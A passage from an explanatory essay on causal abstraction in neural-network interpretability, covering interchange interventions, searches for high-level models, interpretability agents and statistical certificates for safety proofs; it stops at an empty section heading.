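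The team first tried this on a logic task. They trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to predict from six symbols whether "(*A* and *B*) or *C*" was true. *A* means that the third and fifth symbols differ, *B* that the first and sixth differ, and *C* that the second and fourth match. The trained network was right 99.7% of the time.

The team deliberately began with an oversimplified high-level model whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a site in layer 7 that seemed to hold this answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. When the team grouped the inputs, "*A* and *B*" was false throughout the main group, so the answer there was simply *C*. The site may therefore hold only *C*, which would look like the whole answer on those inputs, rather than a noisy version of the answer.

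We can check how well this explains the score. Suppose the site holds only *C*, and *A*, *B* and *C* are independent and each true half the time. If *C* is true in the source, the swap makes the network output "true", as predicted. If *C* is false, the swap succeeds only when "*A* and *B*" has the same value in both inputs, which happens 62.5% of the time. The IIA would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. The high-level model was therefore exactly right for some swaps and systematically wrong for others.

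Swaps also succeeded within the second group, where "*A* and *B*" was true, but this is very weak evidence. The answer is always "true" in that group, so no swap should change it, and even swaps at a site with no effect on the output would succeed.

### Repeating the procedure

The failures between the groups suggested that "*A* and *B*" should be a separate variable, so Li and colleagues added it to the high-level model. DAS found it almost perfectly at one site in layer 7 and less well at a site in layer 5. They grouped the inputs again using the layer 5 site and found that *A* was false throughout the main group. This suggested splitting "*A* and *B*" into *A* and *B*.

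Two rounds produced the full high-level model, in which the network combines *A* with *B* and then combines the result with *C*. This rules out another method, "(*A* or *C*) and (*B* or *C*)", which gives the same answer for every input.

The second round is less convincing than the first. If *A* is false, "*A* and *B*" is false too, so swaps within the main group should again change nothing. Separate DAS searches provide better evidence, since they found *A* at the site in layer 5 and *C* at the original site in layer 7. The researchers also had a list of *A*, *B* and *C* to compare the groups with. In a task where nobody knows the relevant variables, they would have to work out what the inputs in a group have in common.

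### Entities and facts

Li and colleagues then tested language models on more natural tasks. In one, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?". They hypothesized that the model finds the position of the relevant statement in the list, then looks up the name there. If so, when we copy that position from another prompt, the model should name the person at the copied position.

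Only 24% of pairs were linked, so the hypothesis looked poor overall. The grouping showed that it worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but badly for the six in between. The new procedure automatically found this pattern, which earlier researchers had found by examining each position separately.

The team then tested two ways to predict which new prompts the hypothesis would cover. When a simple rule based on the statement's position selected the prompts, 90% of swaps succeeded. A classifier raised this to 98%. It read the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites them as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. These success rates are good evidence of a real boundary, because swaps within the selected group often move the answer from one position to another and so should change it.

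In the last task, which was about facts, the team looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city but not its country, continent or time zone. They used a version of DAS that rewards swaps that change the language and penalises swaps that change anything else. The resulting subspace had an IIA of only 14.3% on test pairs. The procedure found one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities had very low scores.

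Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general. Even this claim may be too strong, because copying the language of one English-speaking city into another should not change the answer. A subspace that has no effect on the output would therefore pass nearly every swap within the English group. It would also produce the same groups, with the most common language first. The 98% scores are therefore no evidence that the subspace holds the language, even for English and Spanish.

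### Using different models for different inputs

When a high-level model leaves some inputs unexplained, we can look for another that fits them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. DAS could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, it found partial evidence for several variables, and *X* + *Y* scored highest among the sums of two numbers.

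When an abstraction is only partly correct, the network may be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. At a given layer, it might already have added *X* and *Y* for some inputs and still hold three separate numbers for others. A combined causal model can represent this by dividing the inputs into groups and using a different high-level model for each group. It assigns inputs that fit none of these models to a trivial model, which contains only the total and doesn't describe how the network reached it.

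The trivial model is always right, so accuracy alone is not a sensible goal. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure two things. Faithfulness is the IIA within the groups, and strength is the share of inputs that the combined model explains without using the trivial model. Researchers choose a minimum faithfulness, and a search then assigns as many inputs as it can by repeatedly picking the candidate model that covers the most remaining inputs at the required faithfulness.

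In layer 7 of the adding network, combined models explained more inputs than single models when the required faithfulness was between 0.9 and 1, but not at 0.8. Pîslar and colleagues found the same trade-off in a logic task with 64 possible inputs. When they required perfect faithfulness, single models explained at most half of the inputs, while one combination of two models explained 75% and another 88%. At 0.8, every model explained all the inputs.

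Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they look, for the same reason as in the language task. One of the logic variables, *X*, is true in 32 of the 64 inputs. Copying *X* between any two of these should change nothing, so an inert site would explain half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness. Among the other 32, the second variable in the 75% combination is true in 16, so another inert site could explain those, bringing the total to 48 of 64, or exactly 75%. The 88% combination is better evidence because two inert sites could not reach that figure. Measuring faithfulness only on swaps that should change the answer would avoid the problem.

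The faithfulness score also leaves out swaps between inputs in different groups. If a combined model has two groups of equal size, this excludes half of all swaps. Pîslar and colleagues don't show how to predict which group a new input belongs to. Their tasks have only 1,000 and 64 inputs, so they could assign each one individually, but a language model would need something like Li and colleagues' classifier.

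### When a local model is worth more than a global one

Suppose one high-level model makes correct predictions for 95% of inputs, and nobody can tell when it is wrong. Another covers only a known 60% of inputs but is correct for 99.9% of those. Over 1,000 typical inputs, the first makes about 50 undetected mistakes, while the second makes fewer than one on average and gives no answer for 400 inputs. If a system can refuse those 400 inputs or pass them to a person, the second model is much better for safety. If the system has to act on every input and single mistakes do little harm, the first is more useful. A model like the first may also be enough for a researcher who only wants a rough idea of how a network works.

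This comparison assumes that we can recognise the 60% before relying on the model. A score for a group researchers picked out afterwards doesn't help with a new input. Errors in recognising the group also count as errors of the high-level model, and people should be able to check the rule for recognising it. In the entity task, anyone can understand "the first three statements and the last one", but swaps within that group succeeded only 90% of the time. The classifier reached 98% by using the model's internal features, which are harder to interpret. I would not treat either as sufficient for a proof, since even 98% is an average over the swaps the team tried.

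The interventions in the proof also have to stay within the group. In the logic task, the only swaps that failed were between groups. A high-level model can therefore work well in two situations and still be wrong about what happens when an action moves the system from one to the other. In the gas simulation, the ideal gas law is accurate at a density of 0.05, but we couldn't use it to prove that a compressor is safe if the compressor raises the density to 0.5.

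## How hard is it to find the right high-level model?

Interchange interventions can test a high-level model only after someone has proposed one. Researchers have to search for both a hypothesis about which variables the network computes and the place in the network where each variable sits. Locating a variable mostly takes computing time, but the search for a hypothesis is much larger, and researchers have usually succeeded only because they already understood the task.

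### The search for a place

In a language model with 32 layers, a prompt of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) gives 32 × 20 = 640 sites where a variable could sit. If the high-level model has three variables, running distributed alignment search for each one at every site takes 1,920 training runs. *Parasite Features* reports that training a similar map took between 2 and 95 minutes on one graphics processor, so the whole search would take between 64 hours and 127 days. The runs are independent, so a laboratory with 100 processors could finish in about 30 hours at most.

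Placing all three variables at once would take far longer. There are 640³, or about 262 million, joint placements, and testing them at 2 minutes each would take one processor about 1,000 years. Requiring each variable to sit in a later layer than the one before still leaves about 40 million placements. Experimenters therefore place variables one at a time and then test the best few combinations together. This shortcut can fail if a network keeps two copies of a variable and can work from either one, because swapping a single copy may change nothing.

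Tests that need less computation can narrow the search. For example, experimenters can swap all the activations at each site, which requires no training, and skip the sites where this never changes the answer. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes CircuitLasso, a statistical method for finding which parts of a network influence one another. The computation it needs grows with the number of pairs of locations (204,480 for 640 sites), so whether it needs less than intervening depends on how many locations researchers include. Even a complete map of these influences would not show what any part represents.

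### The search for a hypothesis

Suppose the input consists of ten yes-or-no values, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. A yes-or-no variable in the high-level model can be "yes" or "no" for each input, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to define it, a number with 309 digits. Even after we had defined ten such variables, there would still be about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose which ones directly affect which others without creating a loop.

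We don't have to try all of these, because the task rules most of them out. Suppose a group of inputs affects the answer only through one yes-or-no variable. For each setting of the group, we list the correct answers for every setting of the other inputs. If there are exactly two different lists, the variable must encode which list applies, so its definition is fixed except for which value we call "yes". If there are more than two lists, one yes-or-no variable isn't enough. Each group of inputs therefore allows at most one useful variable, and there are only 1,024 groups.

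This works because we know the correct answer for every combination of inputs and can list them all in a table. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, the table would have about 10³⁰ rows. Nobody has such a table for a network that has learned to predict an economy or a cell. The argument also assumes that the network solves the task perfectly and that its later layers don't read the group's inputs in some other way.

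Most researchers start from an algorithm they know. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), for instance, uses high-level models that earlier researchers had proposed and verified. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that such a top-down search cannot find a circuit for an algorithm that nobody has specified. One alternative, in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), is to train a learner to predict the effects of interventions without giving it a causal model. The learner's predictions could help researchers choose experiments, but people would still need to turn them into a model they could audit.

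### What worst-case hardness implies

Some problems provably have no fast general solution if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. A small example shows why this affects the search for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour.

Even deciding whether a single neuron can ever affect a network's output is hard in the worst case. Neurons can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a group of them can evaluate any logical formula *F* on the input. Suppose the network outputs the value of another neuron *p* if *F* is true, and 0 otherwise. Then *p* can affect the output only if some input makes *F* true. Deciding whether such an input exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

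In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham found that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable in the worst case, and that some remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough.

These results mean we can't expect a method that is fast and correct for every network. The search could still work on the networks people train, which may have much more regular structure than the hard cases. Engineers routinely solve large satisfiability problems when they check computer chips, even though satisfiability is just as hard in general.

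One input on which *p* changes the output is enough to show that *p* matters, and anyone can check that input quickly, but showing that *p* never matters requires ruling out every input. When we leave *p* out of a high-level model, we claim that it never matters, and a safety proof would depend on that claim. Worst-case hardness is therefore a bigger obstacle to proving that a model is complete than to finding a useful one. It matters most if someone has deliberately hidden a mechanism in the network.

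### Programs from small networks

MIPS, a 2024 method that turns small recurrent networks into Python code, needs no hypothesis about the network's algorithm. Michaud and colleagues kept the search manageable by using tiny networks.

They also avoided most of the search for a suitable network. Their settings allowed about 75 million combinations of width and depth, which they ranked from simplest to most complex. They tried networks at growing steps through this ranking until one solved the task, then repeatedly halved the interval to find a simpler one. This takes a few dozen attempts, each with five random starting points. In 16 of the 62 tasks, the network's memory needed to hold only a single number.

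MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, but this slightly overstates its ability, because seven of the solved tasks only require copying a current or earlier item. MIPS extracted a program for adding binary numbers, but failed for bases 3 to 7. It also extracted a program for keeping a running total modulo 3, but failed for modulo 4 to 8.

Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. Sometimes noise put a few wrong numbers in the lookup table, so no simple formula matched it, although a person might still have recognised the pattern. In other tasks, such as finding the most common number so far, the network used continuous quantities that MIPS could not convert into whole numbers. Many of the failures were narrow, so better engineering would probably have raised the score.

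The binary adder is still the most complete example of extraction followed by proof. The team used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the extracted program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones outside the test set. The proof took manual work and covers the program, not the original network, which is fine if people deploy the program instead.

### Discovering variables without a hypothesis

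Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level model directly from a network's activations. They use the fact that a shared variable can simplify a causal graph. Suppose 40 neurons all influence the same 40 later neurons. Drawing each influence separately takes 1,600 arrows. If all the influence passes through one shared variable, the graph needs only 80 arrows, 40 into the variable and 40 out of it.

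More formally, let *A* be a table in which *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron *i* influences neuron *j*, and 0 otherwise. The method looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, and two smaller tables. *Q*ᵢₖ is 1 if neuron *i* feeds factor *k*, and *R*ⱼₖ is 1 if factor *k* feeds neuron *j*. The tables have to satisfy

*A*ᵢⱼ = 1 exactly when *Q*ᵢₖ = *R*ⱼₖ = 1 for at least one factor *k*

Saulus and colleagues prove that if a system really has this structure, the factors form a causal abstraction of it. They also prove that the arrows have only one solution, apart from the order of the factors, under these main assumptions:

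- Each factor has at least two neurons feeding it.
- Each factor has an anchor on both sides, meaning a neuron that feeds only this factor and a neuron that only this factor feeds.
- The neurons have no hidden common causes, and no influences cancel out exactly.

An anchor is a neuron that feeds only one factor. It influences exactly the neurons that the factor influences, so its connections reveal the factor's. Requiring anchors is less strict than requiring constructive abstraction, in which every neuron belongs to at most one variable.

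The assumptions are still hard to meet. In an ordinary network, each neuron takes its own weighted sum of the previous layer, so a few factors will rarely carry all the influence exactly. Researchers also have to specify how many factors to find. Finding the smallest number is NP-complete, so the method uses gradient descent, which may find a poor solution.

Even a perfect solution does not fully determine the factors' values. Without further assumptions, the method could replace a factor's values with any one-to-one code. If each factor is a weighted sum of neurons, only its scale and zero point remain undetermined, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. People would still have to work out what the factor represents.

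In simulations with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when at least some of the mechanisms were linear. In some of these experiments, randomly mixing the learned factors still gave correlations of 0.58 to 0.65, so the scores overstate how well the learned factors match the true ones. The team trained 60 versions for each simulated graph and kept the one that best fitted held-out data.

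They also tried the method on five small networks that decide whether a number is divisible by 6. Each had 96 neurons, and the team asked for three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. Divisibility by 3 scored only 0.32, on a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships. Both scores were well above those for unrelated properties such as divisibility by 5.

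That comparison is too easy, because divisibility by 2 and by 3 both correlate with the answer. On random numbers, a factor that held only the final answer would correlate at 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and 0.63 with divisibility by 3. So the result is decent evidence that the networks represent whether a number is even, but no evidence that they check divisibility by 3 separately. Saulus and colleagues also did not test whether changing a factor changes the network's answer as predicted, which they name as a next step.

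### Which groupings keep their meaning?

When two discovery runs use different coordinates, we need to know whether they have found the same variable. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, answer this for variables that occupy a block of several coordinates. They assume we already have the blocks and a high-level model that is a constructive abstraction based on them.

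Two kinds of change provably preserve every abstraction built on the blocks. We can re-express the values inside a block in any reversible way, and we can move coordinates around as long as we keep track of which block they belong to. Any other reversible change will break at least one possible abstraction built on the blocks, although it may leave a particular one intact.

The trouble comes from mixing blocks. Let *x* and *y* be two independent bits, and replace *x* with a new coordinate *z* that is 1 when *x* and *y* differ. This loses no information, because we can recover *x* from *z* and *y*. But the intervention "set *x* to 0" becomes "make *z* equal to *y*", which doesn't set one coordinate to a fixed value, so no single coordinate represents *x* in the new description. The spurious alignment in the copy network used a similar mixture when it replaced *q* with *q* − *p*.

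The theorem makes the search a little easier because researchers can change a whole block instead of finding the one correct set of axes inside it. They might also be able to reuse a high-level model in another network by learning how the two networks' blocks correspond.

Zaghw and colleagues tested whether an abstraction could transfer between small autoencoders, which are networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. They trained a reference network and ten others on artificial data with two known blocks. Only four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. In those four, edits transferred from the reference network had the intended effects, with a normalised error of at most 0.012. This shows that a known abstraction can transfer between similar networks. However, the experiment used labelled examples to identify the blocks, so it doesn't show that anyone can find them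 in a language model.

### AI agents that propose and test hypotheses

People usually find a hypothesis by making an educated guess, testing it and revising it. Language models can now do the same. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HYVE that explains one component of a network at a time:

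1. It plans an observation, writes code to inspect the component's activations, and summarises the results.
2. It proposes what the component does.
3. It designs an intervention to test the proposal and runs the code.
4. If the test refutes the proposal, it tries again, up to three times in total.

The team tested HYVE on 84 small transformers that use known algorithms for tasks such as counting, sorting or detecting spam words. HYVE received the relevant components in advance. It had to assign each component one of five types of role and then describe the task. The team also tried three of the language models on ten components that earlier researchers had linked to adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B.

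| Language model running HYVE | Correct role labels | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without errors | Correct explanations in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

An agent that always chose the most common label would get 44% of the labels right. The small transformers averaged only two relevant components each, so the Llama results are more informative, although they cover only ten components. Gemini described the small transformers' tasks best but did worst on Llama. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's activations were correlated with the answer, a mistake people can also make with probes.

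The models were better at proposing hypotheses than at testing them. When Khan and colleagues checked a sample of 17 components, nearly all the hypotheses from the three stronger models followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its experiments often left part of the hypothesis untested.

An agent can also reach the right answer without testing anything. When Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, attempted 31 of the tasks without HYVE's fixed procedure, it described them as accurately as HYVE running on the same language model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the examples and never loaded the network. For a world model, such an answer would be a plausible description of the task but not evidence about the network.

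*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader system that chooses its own hypotheses within a topic. The system draws on about 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a database of 43 million papers from other fields, and it can use 32 standard methods for analysing networks. One agent proposes hypotheses, another runs experiments, a third checks the results, and a fourth decides what to revise.

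The team measured Mechanist's reliability by giving it the main claims of 16 recent papers and asking it to test them without seeing the papers. Human experts gave it 83% for experimental design and 92% for carrying out the experiments. These scores were roughly 9 to 13 percentage points above Claude Code's, but they fell to 67% for papers on safety. This is strong evidence that agents can test a hypothesis they are given, but every claim in the exercise had already appeared in a paper.

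The evidence about Mechanist's own hypotheses is weaker. A language model scored them for novelty, impact and testability, so a false hypothesis could get the top score. The case studies are more useful. In one, Mechanist studied how Pythia-1B answers when a prompt attributes a false belief to someone. Switching off one attention head, a component that moves information between words, cut the model's accuracy on what the person believes from 86% to 34%. Switching off three other heads cut its accuracy on the actual facts from 78% to 21% and raised its accuracy on the person's belief to 100%.

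Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for its own knowledge and other people's beliefs. The result also roughly fits a simpler explanation, in which one head copies information from the prompt and the others promote remembered facts. Interchange interventions could help distinguish between these two high-level models. Mechanist still found parts that matter, and quickly proposing a plausible explanation for them is valuable even if the explanation needs more testing.

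### How much would stronger agents help?

Stronger agents should make the ordinary search much easier. They can write the high-level model as a program, run the 1,920 trainings in parallel, and use failed swaps to split variables further, as Li and colleagues did by grouping inputs. Many of HYVE's failures were programming errors, such as lists of the wrong shape, and better coding models should make fewer of them. For tasks that resemble published ones, finding a reasonable first hypothesis is probably no longer the main obstacle.

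Such an agent could skip most of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possibilities by guessing well, but good guesses depend on familiar ideas. An agent that knows school arithmetic will suggest that a language model adds by carrying a 1, and it may need many failed experiments before it suggests that the model adds numbers on several circles. Saulus and colleagues give protein folding as an example of a task where people don't know what algorithm to expect. There, an agent would have to discover new science to describe the network, although a highly capable agent might manage that.

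More guesses also mean more chances to pass a test by luck, so researchers have to correct for the number of hypotheses an agent has tried. An agent that optimises for high IIA could also find parasite features much faster than a person. Stronger agents therefore make it more important to use tests that a wrong hypothesis is likely to fail, such as running the same search with a hypothesis known to be false.

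Even very capable agents can't remove worst-case hardness. If a proof needs to establish that nothing outside the high-level model affects the output, they may face a network for which this takes too long. People could respond by choosing networks that are easier to analyse, or by training networks to be that way.

### Training the network to fit the model

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, reverse the search. They choose a high-level model and a site for each variable, and then train the network to behave as the model predicts. They call this interchange intervention training. Its loss for one variable is

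*L*(θ) = Σ ℓ( *f*_θ(*x*, *x′*), *g*(*x*, *x′*) )

The sum runs over pairs of base and source inputs, and θ stands for the network's weights. As before, *f* is the network's output after the swap and *g* is the high-level model's prediction, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. The loss resembles that of DAS, but training changes the weights and keeps the sites fixed. The swapped activations depend on both inputs, so each training step adjusts the layers before the site based on both runs.

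A tiny network shows the effect. It decides whether two inputs are both true by computing

*h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

and answering "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1. It gets all four inputs right. But if we take the base "false, true" and copy *h*₁ from the source "true, false", the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers "false". If *h*₁ really stood for the first input, the answer would be "true". The network fails 6 of its 32 possible swaps, for an IIA of 81.25%. After one training step on a failed swap, it passes all of them.

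If the loss is zero over all pairs, the high-level model matches the network under every swap of that variable. In practice, researchers use only a sample of the pairs, and the loss rarely reaches zero, so they still have to measure IIA afterwards.

In the first experiment, the network was given images of four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top-left digit determined which of the other three the network had to report. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions in the training images, and the test required the network to report those digits in those positions.

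| Training method | Correct answers on the test | IIA on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Extra images made by swapping parts of existing ones | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, while also training the network to make each digit readable at its site | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange intervention training without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

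The last row shows that much of the successful version's benefit came from also copying digits between different positions, such as from the top left to the top right. This trained the later layers on combinations missing from the training images. Training with the extra images did something similar, so it is a fairer comparison than ordinary training, and the successful version's advantage over it is small.

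The method had a clearer advantage in the third experiment, which returned to the sentence-comparison task that BERT had only partly solved in the logical way. With the extra training, BERT reached nearly 100% on both accuracy and IIA when the variable was in layer 6 or later. Training on additional sentences also produced nearly perfect answers, but BERT's IIA was very low, which means it had not learned to use the intended variable at the intended site.

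In the second, harder experiment, the network had to follow instructions to move through a grid, and the test included directions and route lengths that it had not seen in training. Combining interchange intervention training with direct training on the variables raised accuracy from 0% to 15% for new directions, and from 6% to 26% for longer routes. IIA was only 12% and 8%, so the high-level model was a poor description of what the network did on these tests. Giving a network the right structure during training does not ensure that it will use that structure in unfamiliar situations.

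This method requires people to know the high-level model beforehand. If we already had a complete and accurate world model, we could use it in the safety proof without training a network to copy it. People also have to choose suitable sites in the network. In the digit task, sites close to the output did not work, and each variable had to be placed directly above its part of the image.

The method is more useful when people know only part of the model. In the digit task, the high-level model specified how to use the four digits, and the network learned how to recognise them. A hospital could similarly specify how a patient's condition, drug dose and allergies should affect a decision, while a network learns to recognise the condition from scans. A proof could then use the specified structure, but it would still need separate evidence that the network recognises the condition correctly.

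Researchers can also use the method to make test cases. The transformers in the HYVE benchmark were made with an extended version that also discourages components outside the chosen circuit from affecting the output. Because these transformers' algorithms are known, researchers can tell when a search method or an agent has found the wrong one.

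## What kinds of guarantee can be attached to an abstraction?

Once researchers have a high-level model, they need to tell other people how far to rely on it. A score from a few thousand swaps is not enough for a safety proof. The proof needs a certificate that states what the researchers guarantee, for which inputs and interventions, and with what confidence. They can aim for three kinds of guarantee:

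- A *statistical certificate* limits how often the high-level model is wrong on average, over a chosen distribution of inputs and interventions. It has a confidence level, such as 95%.
- A *proof over a bounded region* limits the error for every input in the region, such as all the images that differ only slightly from a given photo.
- A *sound abstraction* is a simplified model whose possible outcomes include everything the real system can do.

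### What makes an abstraction sound

Suppose the real system is a water tank. Its exact state *x* includes the water level, the temperature and the condition of every valve. Let *F*(*x*) be the set of exact states that the tank could be in one minute later. An abstraction map *a* sorts the exact states into "normal", "high" and "overflowing", and a high-level model *G* lists which of these three could follow each one. The model is sound if, for every exact state *x*,

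*a*(*F*(*x*)) ⊆ *G*(*a*(*x*))

On the left, we let the tank run for a minute and then describe the result. On the right, we describe the tank first and then look up what the high-level model allows. The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. An exact transformation requires the two sides to be equal, while a sound abstraction may allow outcomes that never happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general definition, which handles probabilities and lets one exact state have several descriptions. Their condition is *f*∘*a* ⪯ *a*∘*g*, where *f* is the real system's behaviour, *a* maps exact states to simplified ones, and *g* is the high-level model's behaviour. Here *f*∘*a* must mean "first *f*, then *a*", because *f* cannot act on the simplified states that *a* produces. In the more common notation, where the function on the right acts first, the condition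 is *a*∘*f* ⪯ *g*∘*a*.

A model that is sound for one step is sound for many. If the high-level model has no route from "normal" to "overflowing" within an hour, the tank has none either, because every real minute matches a step that the model allows. But the model may also allow routes that the tank can't take, so it can be used to prove that an outcome is impossible, but not that one is possible.

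### An accurate model can be unsound

Here are two high-level models of the tank:

| State now | What the tank does in the next minute | Sharp model | Vague model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal (99%) or high (1%) | Normal | Normal or high |
| High | Normal (99%) or overflowing (1%) | Normal | Any state |
| Overflowing | Stays overflowing | Overflowing | Any state |

The sharp model is right 99% of the time until the tank overflows, and 100% of the time afterward. But it is unsound, because it leaves out two things the tank can do. It predicts that a normal tank will never overflow, while the real tank overflows after 10,100 minutes on average, or about a week.

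The vague model is sound, although it never predicts a single outcome. We can use it to prove that a normal tank won't overflow within the next minute. If we made it so vague that any state could follow any other, it would remain sound, but we couldn't prove anything useful. A useful model has to include every dangerous possibility while ruling out enough of the others to prove something.

### Certificates from sampling

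*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to turn the score from a sample of swaps into a statistical certificate. Researchers first state how they choose the inputs and interventions, and how they score each trial between 0 and 1. The certificate then covers the average score over all the trials they could have drawn, not just the ones they ran.

If they fix the number of trials *n* in advance, they can use Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is within

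√( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

of the average in the sample. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, *n* has to be ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 runs. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

This guarantee fails if the researchers check the score every 100 runs and stop when it looks good, because each check is another chance for the score to be high by luck. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true average, so researchers can stop whenever they like.

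The simplest way to build one is to divide the 5% chance of error among the checks. The first check gets about 3%, the second 0.76%, and the *n*th gets 6 × 5% / (π²*n*²), which adds up to 5% over infinitely many checks. This takes a lot of computation, since a margin of one percentage point now requires about 139,000 runs.

Asiaee also treats the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the high-level model is wrong 10% of the time. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. If the gambler reaches £20, we can reject the claim. When the network and the high-level model nearly always agree, the gambler gets there quickly. In Asiaee's experiments, betting reduced the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30.

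### Certifying smaller versions of a network

Asiaee tested these methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. The high-level models were smaller versions of the network that kept 64, 128 or 256 neurons in the second hidden layer. In each trial, some of the kept neurons in both the original and the smaller network took their activations from a different image. The trial succeeded if both networks then chose the same digit.

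When each kept neuron had a 50% chance of being swapped, none of the smaller networks could be certified as 90% accurate, and the best estimate was 68.9%. With a 10% chance, several passed:

| Neurons kept | Estimated accuracy | Runs to certify 90% by betting | Runs with the simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 with the most varied activations | 99.0% | 64 | 1,141 |
| 256, with the others merged into them | 98.4% | 93 | 1,219 |
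| 256 chosen at random | 95.4% | 249 | 3,549 |
| The 128 with the most varied activations | 91.7% | 4,725 | Over 10,000 |

The 64 runs are close to the minimum possible. The method limits the size of each bet, so when the claimed error rate is 10%, the gambler's money can grow by at most 5% per run, and reaching £20 takes at least 62 runs. Comparing the original network with itself also takes 64 runs.

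I think these certificates provide little evidence about explanations. A network with half of the layer's neurons removed at random still passed the milder test. Swapping one neuron in ten probably leaves the recognised digit unchanged in most trials, so two networks can agree because both recognise the original image. The smaller networks are also no easier to understand than the large one.

In a second experiment, Asiaee certified circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, using prompts in which one of two people gives something to the other. Restoring the circuits' normal activations in a corrupted prompt recovered 96% to 97% of the model's preference for the right name. All of the circuits passed the 90% mark within 118 runs, so the certificates give little reason to prefer one to another. Asiaee says that the method certifies an estimate and cannot establish that the abstraction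 captures the right causal structure, since even a spurious alignment can receive a perfect certificate.

Researchers can also sample suspicious swaps more often, as long as they give each of those results less weight in the average. In Asiaee's comparison, this brought no clear benefit. Ordinary random sampling took the fewest runs at the median, both to certify a good abstraction and to reject a poor one.

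### Correcting for many hypotheses

A 95% certificate allows a 5% chance of error for one hypothesis. If an AI agent tests 1,000 wrong hypotheses and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 50 will pass. The standard correction is to divide the allowed error δ by the number of hypotheses *K*. With 1,000 hypotheses, each has to pass at 99.995% confidence, and the chance that any wrong one passes is then at most 5%.

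The required number of runs grows only with the logarithm of *K*. For a margin of one percentage point, each of the 1,000 hypotheses needs about 53,000 runs instead of 18,400. With a million hypotheses, each would need about 87,500.

The correction works only if researchers count every hypothesis they tried, including the ones they abandoned. They can't do this with distributed alignment search, because training a rotation amounts to comparing infinitely many alignment maps. It is simpler to choose the best hypothesis using one set of input pairs and certify only that hypothesis on a second, fresh set. The certification then needs no correction, as long as nobody returns to the search after seeing the result and reuses the second set.

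### How many runs does a rare failure take?

A margin of one percentage point is far too wide for a system in which one failure could be a disaster. The number of runs needed to find an error grows in proportion to its rarity. About 3,000 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the high-level model is wrong in fewer than one case in 1,000, and about 3 million are needed for one in a million. If one run fails, the one-in-a-million bound needs about 4.7 million runs in total.

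Hoeffding's inequality would require over a trillion runs for the same purpose, because it doesn't take advantage of how rarely the failures occur.

At 100 runs a second, 3 million runs take a little over eight hours. This is practical, but establishing a failure rate of one in a trillion would take about 950 years. A rate of one in a million may be too high, since a system that makes a million decisions a day would fail about once a day.

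Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. "Probably" here means about 63% confidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the distance without a failure 37% of the time. They also point out that the result holds only if driving conditions stay the same. Other drivers might, for example, get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

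### Proofs about circuits

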